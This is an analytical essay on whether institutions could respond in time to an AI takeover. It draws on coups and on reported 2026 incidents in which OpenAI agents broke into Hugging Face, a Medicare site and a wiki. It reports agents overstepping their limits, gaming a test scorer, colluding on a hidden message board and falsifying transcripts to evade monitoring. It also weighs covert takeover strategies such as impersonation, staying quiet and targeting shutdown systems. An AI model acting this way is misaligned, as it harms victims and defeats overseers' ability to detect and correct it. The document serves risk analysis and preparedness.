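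Crowds may be the hardest of these defences to use against an AI system. The demonstrators in Moscow and Seoul could not have beaten the troops in a fight, but stopping them would have meant hurting fellow citizens, which many soldiers were unwilling to do. An AI system may have no such reluctance. A crowd could still put pressure on the company staff or officials whose help the system needed. But if people could not tell who was behind an attack, as in the first days in Crimea, they might demonstrate against the wrong target or stay at home.

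Human plotters also have to trust each other, and soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. The Turkish officers who switched off their phones and watched television were waiting to see which side that would be. Copies of a single AI system might not have this problem, although nobody can be sure they would cooperate. They also would not need to wait until a city was asleep, and if somebody discovered their plan, they could probably make a new one faster than the Turkish officers did.

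An AI system that recruited human helpers could be exposed the way the Turkish plot was, because any of them could change their mind and report it, as Karaca did. Karaca knew where to take his information, but the worried employees in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues do not know whom to contact in government.

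## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed, disclosed and acted on?

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) had found a way into an agency website. It wrote to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Like the employees in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, OpenAI had not worked out whom in government to tell.

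In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI systems went beyond their limits. These incidents are a poor guide to how a takeover would unfold, because none of the systems was trying to seize power and most were taking tests at the time. They are better evidence of how fast companies and governments respond.

### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses on its public models so that the test would measure the agents' full ability.

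Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

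OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had detected signs of trouble long before July. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
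| 5 July | Staff investigated a crash and found that agents had taken over an internal software server | OpenAI took the server offline that day and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team was responding to an intrusion | It cut the agents' network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
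| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a separate intrusion into its own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The staff on call found the right test and knew that agents were using the server as a message board. But they did not know how much this mattered, much like the US Justice Department with the odd server in the SolarWinds case. By early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had still not understood how important the message board was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

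OpenAI's repair also failed quickly. The company brought a rebuilt server online at 1.16 a.m. UTC on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours later. Staff had fixed a fault in the software, but the agents still had a reason to look for another. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and neutralising it applies here, even though the system was a set of test agents on the developer's own computers.

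This account of events inside OpenAI rests almost entirely on the company's own word. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, but their review did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The company could also remove non-public information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave its agents.

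Accounts also differ on small details. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

### How Hugging Face responded

The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 4.38 a.m. on Saturday 11 July and ran their first commands there at 4.07 p.m. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary of Hugging Face's own report, puts the agents' last action at 2.14 p.m. on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut them off. It dates their administrator-level access to 10.43 p.m. on 11 July, so they held it for more than 39 hours.

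Several of Hugging Face's security tools gave signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weaker.

The response may not have been the only reason the attack ended. noze counts 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July and 1,130 on 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know. The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut the connection, so its record does not show how long a team would need to stop agents that kept going.

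Hugging Face used AI to find the attack and then to reconstruct it, sorting through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost.

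OpenAI learned largely by accident that it was responsible for the attack. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied, a week after the attack ended, that it had already cancelled two because the attacker had stolen them.

OpenAI then moved much faster. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, told the public on 21 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models behind most of the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the family. OpenAI therefore needed nine days to find every running version of an AI system it was trying to switch off, even though it had full control of its own computers.

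While staff investigated on 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### A break-in that Australia did not notice

The Medicare incident began before the attack on Hugging Face but was discovered after it. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the break-in during a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face.

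Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to send the email. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline at 6 p.m. that day, 88 days after the break-in.

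The news then moved slowly through government. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and told its minister's advisers on 17 September. The prime minister's office heard two days later. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, heard the same day, after an adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it, explaining that "we will get asked when they were advised".

The "low" rating was reasonable for a privacy breach, since the website held mostly aggregate statistics. But it was based on what the agent took. An AI system that ignores a refusal and breaks into a government computer is a warning about the system itself, whatever the files contain, and the agency's procedure had no step to check for that kind of warning. OpenAI has likewise admitted that its agents' new behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

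The table breaks each of the two incidents into the four delays. Hugging Face and OpenAI have separate columns because they were responding to different parts of the same problem.

| Delay | Hugging Face, responding to the intrusion | OpenAI, responding to its agents | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 2 days, from 11 July | 2 weeks, from the first message on 12 May to about 26 May | Up to 55 days, to 12 August |
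| Recognition | Hours to see an intrusion, 7 more days to learn whose agents they were | 55 days, to 20 July | 34 days, to 15 September |
| Authorisation | None needed | Less than a day | Hours |
| Execution | Hours, on 13 July | 3 to 5 days for most of the shutdown, 9 for all of it | Hours |

Recognition took longest at OpenAI, even though everyone who had to agree on the danger worked there. Authorisation was quick in every column because OpenAI, Hugging Face and Services Australia each controlled the computers they needed to switch off. An agency trying to stop someone else's AI system would not have that control.

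Services Australia never detected the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If most of them had also noticed nothing, then the discovery of such incidents depends heavily on developers searching their own logs and choosing to share the results.

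### Who told the public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

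OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

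| Incident | Agents acted | Public learned | Who broke the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July | The victim, which did not yet know whose agents they were |
| Medicare website | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| German wiki | Before September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | 30 July | The developer |

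The developer was the first to make the incident public in only one of the four cases. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learned to share even partial information. His explanation is plausible, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong and false alarms do harm. But waiting also suits a company that would rather not publish bad news. If a developer waits, the authorities' recognition lag cannot begin until its investigation ends, unless somebody else notices the incident first.

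No American law required OpenAI to disclose the German incident, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Fortune gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but it would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the deadlines in the EU's code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm, and that thousands of agent posts on a disused website don't clearly count as either. A rule based on harm will miss the incidents that would give the earliest warning, because those tend to happen before anyone is hurt.

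Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would already tell the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

### The pauses that companies chose

After July both companies halted some of their own work. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

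Another incident followed at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. AP linked the wider pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

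A company can therefore authorise a pause within hours or days when it believes its own systems are at fault. The September incident came two months after OpenAI had shut down the models behind the July attack and promised better monitoring. OpenAI caught this one sooner than the July attack, which is some evidence that its monitoring had improved, but this is only one case.

OpenAI has also set itself targets for responding to alerts. Its monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would have to show that continuing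 was safe. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it designed that monitoring with the July attack in mind, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

### How Washington reacted

Hugging Face had told law enforcement agencies about the attack by 16 July. At the end of that month, Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI knew, and the FBI declined to comment. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its maker. A jury convicted Morris under that law in 1990. Schneier adds that if a Chinese company's model had done the same, it would have been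 an international crisis.

Intent is one possible answer, since Morris chose to release his program whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in. Schneier's point about China matters more for reaction times, because it suggests that officials judge how serious an AI incident is partly by who is to blame. For the first week nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the evidence had pointed to a foreign rival, Washington might have reacted much faster but against the wrong country.

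Official steps came slowly. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was not a response to the attack.

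On 29 September, 70 days after the admission, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo (2026).

None of this was meant to stop an attack in progress, so 70 days is not a fair measure of how quickly Washington would react in an emergency. The attack was over by the time the public learned of it, and the damage was modest. But governments could learn from a smaller incident like this one, and ten weeks later the main result was a promise by the companies to check themselves. Australia was told of its breach on 10 September, announced a taskforce two weeks later and questioned OpenAI in parliament on 6 October. It does not expect to introduce AI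 safety legislation until 2027.

### Would people notice a real takeover sooner?

One reason for optimism is that an AI system seizing power would have to do much more than these agents did. The Medicare agent read some files on an old statistics website, and the German wiki had almost no visitors. Banks, power grids and armed forces employ people to watch their systems all day. Hugging Face, a fairly small company with an ordinary security team, found its intruders within about two days. The agents in the July attack also ran without many of the safeguards on public models, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged their behaviour. Developers are now searching hard as well, and in the week before the Australian hearing OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records.

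However, the agents made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. For weeks they left each other notes in plain English on a shared server, and in early July they used it so heavily that it crashed. They did try to conceal their cheating from the test's scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. A system planning a takeover would have a strong reason to falsify the records that its developers read, and OpenAI's new monitoring depends on those records.

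The known discoveries also depended on visible disruption or luck. OpenAI found the compromised server because it had crashed, and learned about the Hugging Face attack because both companies held the same stolen credentials. It found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its old records. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A later system that is better at hiding might give no such warning before it acts.

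The pessimistic case is stronger for the covert phase of a takeover, and the optimistic case is stronger for the open phase. But hiding would also slow an AI system down. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack failed. The agents got in by trying many things quickly, which set off many signals. A system trying to avoid alarms would have to try fewer things and wait longer between them. That would give defenders more time if they were looking, though the people who looked on 27 June decided that the test could continue.

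## Would a cyber-led takeover outrun the response?

OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access to Hugging Face's servers for more than 39 hours, but this never gave them power over anybody. To take power, a system would have to break into enough computers, keep control of them after people noticed, and then use them to make people obey.

Of these three steps, breaking in can take minutes or hours, and keeping access can last for months. Nobody knows how long the third step, turning control of machines into control of people, would take, because no hacker has done it. The takeover becomes irreversible only at the end, so a response that comes far too late to prevent the break-in may still be in time to prevent the takeover.

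### Breaking in

The fastest attacks exploit the same flaw on every machine. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers, most of those vulnerable to it, in roughly ten minutes. During its first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a one-minute delay would have let it grow more than a hundredfold, and no official could have approved a response that quickly.

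An attacker that has to find a different way into each network needs longer. The best measurements of how AI systems do this come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

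| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 in the first report, 3 in a later one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

The first GPT-5.5 score comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The later GPT-5.5 score and the newer Mythos version's score come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. AISI limited how much text a model could process in each run, not how long it could take, so these scores show how far the models got but are weak evidence of how fast they worked.

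AISI did publish times for a harder range, Zero Energy. It spent five months building this network, with stronger security and no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

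*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. NHS England took about seven hours from the start of the WannaCry attack to declare a major incident. OpenAI's email to Services Australia about the Medicare break-in went unread for more than twice as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

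An AI system could also attack many networks at once. For people, breaking into a thousand companies takes a thousand times as much labour as breaking into one, or much more time. An AI system with enough computing power could run a thousand copies and finish in about the same time as it would take to attack one. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000.

Only someone already on duty could decide quickly enough. OpenAI's new target gives its staff about an hour to receive an alert and either explain it or pause the activity, which is much shorter than even the fastest run. An official who has to ask a minister would probably still be waiting for an answer when the attack ended.

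### What a range without defenders leaves out

These times come from attacks on networks that nobody was defending. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy runs automatic protection on its machines, but it has no security team, and no person or AI responds to incidents.

A real intruder would have to choose between speed and stealth, because rapid failed attempts set off alarms. An intruder moving fast against an alert security team might lose its connection long before it reached its goal. Slowing down to avoid detection could turn 15 hours into weeks, which would help an intruder that nobody was looking for but hurt one with a deadline.

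Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design of Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who says the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team" and do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

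Other features made the test easier than real life. Because of a set-up error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. The researchers had to turn off one Windows security feature, and the software lacked the newest updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

In other respects, the tests may understate what models could do in a real attack. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI treats its results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve a model's performance. However, it ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. That matters a lot when judging the threat from a criminal using the public version, who would face those safeguards, but less for a system that escapes from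 its developer's own tests, since OpenAI had also switched off some of its safeguards before the July attack.

AISI has shown that current models can take over a fairly secure network in less than a day when nobody interferes. It plans to test them on ranges with live monitoring and incident response. Until it has those results, nobody can say how much a good security team would slow such a model down.

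### Amodei's six to twelve months

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known forecast of a cyber-led disaster, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to seize "the entire internet" and keep hold of it through a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker.

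This statement concerns when a takeover might become possible, which is 6 to 12 months out, between March and September 2027. Many readers took it as a statement about how fast a takeover would be, but Amodei does not estimate how long the swarm would need once it started. It might need an afternoon or several weeks. Governments have the 6 to 12 months to prepare, but they would not get six months to respond to an attack already under way.

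That is very little time compared with how long past lawmaking has taken. The American emergency laws passed within weeks only because a disaster had already happened, and the rule on reporting cyberattacks will have taken almost five years. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes a bill by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would make developers of advanced models keep the ability to turn them off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown if a threat emerged. The bill would give the government a power it may otherwise have to ask for during an attack, but a shutdown order would work best while the system still ran on its developer's computers.

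Amodei gives two reasons for his worry. He believes AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors, and he thinks the July attack was harmless mainly because the agents weren't capable enough. AISI's measurements give a rough sense of how much more capable they might become. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks would become 2.4 to 6 times longer over Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, so the increase may be larger. But nobody knows how much more capable a swarm would have to be to take over the internet, so his date couldn't be confirmed even if the trend were accurate.

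Several security specialists reject the forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls such a takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls it far-fetched and says that people who predict it do not show how it would happen. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the variety of equipment "is a defense", since an attacker would find no central switch and no single operating system to compromise.

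Others think variety protects less than it seems. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel points out that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to do damage around the world. NotPetya and the SolarWinds hack both spread through software updates that customers trusted. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, compares rogue AI to an invasive species and thinks it could, in principle, take over the internet.

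The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, before any model had completed The Last Ones.

Much of this argument is about the word "entire". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack would not have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster. A takeover would not have to either. A system seeking power has no use for most home routers or disused German wikis, but would target banks, electricity, military communications and the computers from which people could switch it off. Misra's argument about variety is weaker for so short a list of targets. But these are among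 the most closely watched networks, and the ranges do not show how models perform when someone is watching.

### Holding on after discovery

Defenders who discover an intruder still have to remove it. *Zero Botnets*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, praises the companies and non-profit groups that take down botnets but argues that they cannot clear the internet of them. Even police operations can have short-lived effects. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a large criminal botnet, but its operators had it running again by November.

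An AI botnet would have a weakness that Emotet did not, because the most capable AI models need specialised chips, which sit mostly in data centres. Ordinary malware is a small program that runs on any hijacked machine and costs its operator almost nothing. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, calls the need for chips "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the botnet's AI agents rely on a commercial model, its developer can see what they do and cut them off. If they rely on a model that anyone can download, they still need chips that somebody has to pay for. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds that chips are scarce and subject to export controls, so an AI system would need human help to get many more of them.

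Responders can shut down a model only if they can find where it is running. OpenAI took nine days to find every running version of the models behind the July attack, even though all of them were on its own computers. A stolen copy could be running in several countries, on rented machines whose owners do not know what their customers are doing. Freely downloadable models are also catching up in hacking ability. AISI found that they trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026, although it cautions that they may not match the more recent jumps.

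Cutting off the model would not give owners back control of their hijacked machines, and programs it had left on them could still do harm. But those programs could not develop new techniques, so defenders would face the familiar task of removing malware.

Gruetzemacher's plan for containing a rogue system also targets the five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Authorities could end its global reach by denying it one of them, although it might survive in places. If the attack has spread across borders, such measures require international coordination or action on another country's territory without its consent. He concedes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

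The table compares the three clocks with response times from earlier emergencies.

| Clock | How long the attacker takes or lasts | How long responders have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | About 10 minutes for Slammer, 5 to 43 hours for the Astra models on Zero Energy | About 2 days for Hugging Face to find its intruders, a median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases |
| Holding on | Until defenders cut off the networks and data centres it needs | 9 days for OpenAI to find every version of its models, 65 days for US carriers to declare Salt Typhoon gone |
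| Gaining power over people | Unknown | 6 to 50 hours to defeat the three failed coups |

A break-in would usually be over before anyone noticed it or decided how to respond. How long the attacker kept access would depend much more on what defenders had prepared beforehand. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can isolate infected systems while keeping critical services running, and to fix known flaws within hours. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for a full fix. A bank that can disconnect its payment system from everything else might end the attacker's access in an hour, but one that has never tried would first have to find out which systems depend on each other, probably while the attacker watched.

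### From machines to people

Dhamani thinks the more useful question is what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei puts the harm in his scenario at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be an economic disaster but not a takeover. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told CBS News that swarms could steal money, disrupt hospitals, manipulate markets and interfere with electricity. Ransomware gangs already do some of this for money, but they don't govern anyone.

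A purely cyber-led takeover might fail because people can disconnect their machines, rebuild them and use force against whoever stands in the way. They have done the first two during cyberattacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff drove to the substations and restored it by hand within six hours. Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days after the NotPetya malware attack. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet in under an hour to stop mass protests. The protesters stayed on the streets and the president resigned two weeks later, which suggests that people can still organise against a ruler when the network is down.

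Unless the attacker controlled robots and factories, it would also need the people it was attacking to run power stations and replace broken parts. It could threaten to black out a city, but a long blackout would also shut down the data centres there once their backup fuel ran out.

One objection is that modern societies depend on networks too, so nobody would order a disconnection in time. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would want to be certain before ordering a shutdown that could harm billions of people, and that a deceptive AI system could keep them in doubt. Governments also face the problem Misra notes, that the internet has no central switch. Egypt could disconnect quickly because a handful of companies carried almost all of its traffic, but the United States has thousands of internet providers.

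This reply is stronger for large disconnections than for small ones. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down its whole pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel on the US East Coast, about an hour after an employee found a ransom note. The hackers had reached the company's office computers but, as far as it knew, not the pipeline's controls. The shutdown left drivers queuing for petrol for days, but staff had ordered it quickly because they had the authority and feared something worse. The Egyptian government also acted quickly once it believed its own survival was at stake.

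An AI system would do better not to provoke that fear. It could leave the electricity on and quietly use its access to move money or send orders in other people's names. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but thinks they might impersonate people and issue false commands. If the system acted this quietly, officials would have little reason to accept the disruption of disconnecting. But its power would then come from the people who obeyed the orders or took the money, and it would have to keep them obeying after somebody became suspicious. Hacking would give it a way to start a persuasion-led or weapons-led takeover, but would not be enough on its own.

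Matt Chessen, a technical expert at the research organisation RAND, told CBS News that AI will outsmart people in ways they cannot foresee. That is possible, but nobody can estimate how long a method would take if nobody can describe it. Gruetzemacher draws on work by two other RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who argue that even a superintelligent system cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits. Defences built on those limits would probably slow it down, and would push it towards riskier methods such as persuading people, where it has a significant chance of failing or being caught.

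For now, the ability to disconnect and rebuild makes it unlikely that an AI could hold power for long through hacking alone. That ability could weaken without any attack as people gradually lose skills, which Gruetzemacher expects to happen during slow capture. The Ukrainian electricity companies recovered within hours because their staff still knew how to work the switches by hand. Utilities that have relied on automatic controls for longer may have fewer people who can do this.

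## Would a weapons-led takeover outrun the response?

People can end a cyberattack by disconnecting and rebuilding their computers, but only if they are alive and free to do so. A weapons-led takeover would target those people directly. An AI system might release engineered pathogens, command robots and drones, or turn armed forces' own weapons against them.

No AI system has tried any of this, so the times in the table are rough estimates based on past attacks, wartime production and published scenarios.

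| Weapon | Preparation | First use to point of no return | What people would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Unknown, perhaps months to years | Weeks to months | Sick people |
| Robots and drones | Years to build, perhaps hours or days to hack | Hours to days for one country, longer for the world | Factories, long before any attack |
| Existing arsenals | Unknown | Under an hour for a nuclear strike, weeks or more for other wars | The attack itself |

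### Pathogens and vaccines

Human attackers have struggled to prepare biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent years trying to make them. Its biological attacks failed, and the authorities did not recognise them as attacks at the time. An AI system could have far more expertise than the cult, but laboratory experiments would still take days or weeks, and people or machines would have to carry them out.

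Doctors would probably see the first signs of an attack, but they might not recognise it as one. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon made 751 people ill by deliberately contaminating food in restaurants. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among kitchen staff. Investigators established the truth a year later, after the sect's leader accused his former aides. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax, a bacterial disease, to American news organisations on about 18 September. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, 16 days later, and the FBI took until 2008 to name a culprit.

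Doctors can treat patients without knowing who made them ill, so slow attribution need not delay the medical response. Developing a vaccine takes much longer. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 327 days after the virus's genome became public. Moderna had first given its vaccine to a volunteer 66 days after the genome's release. Most of the wait was therefore for trials to show that the vaccines were safe and effective, and for building up production. A year after Britain began vaccinating the public, just over half of the world's people had received a dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

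The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency approval and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccine research, promoted the idea in 2021, and the leaders of the G7 countries backed it that June. It was still a target at the start of 2026, and no new pandemic had tested it. The most encouraging evidence comes from known viruses. Rwanda began a trial of a Marburg virus vaccine nine days after it declared an outbreak in 2024, and Uganda began one for Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after it declared an outbreak in 2025. Both trials used candidate vaccines that scientists had developed years before. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest against COVID-19.

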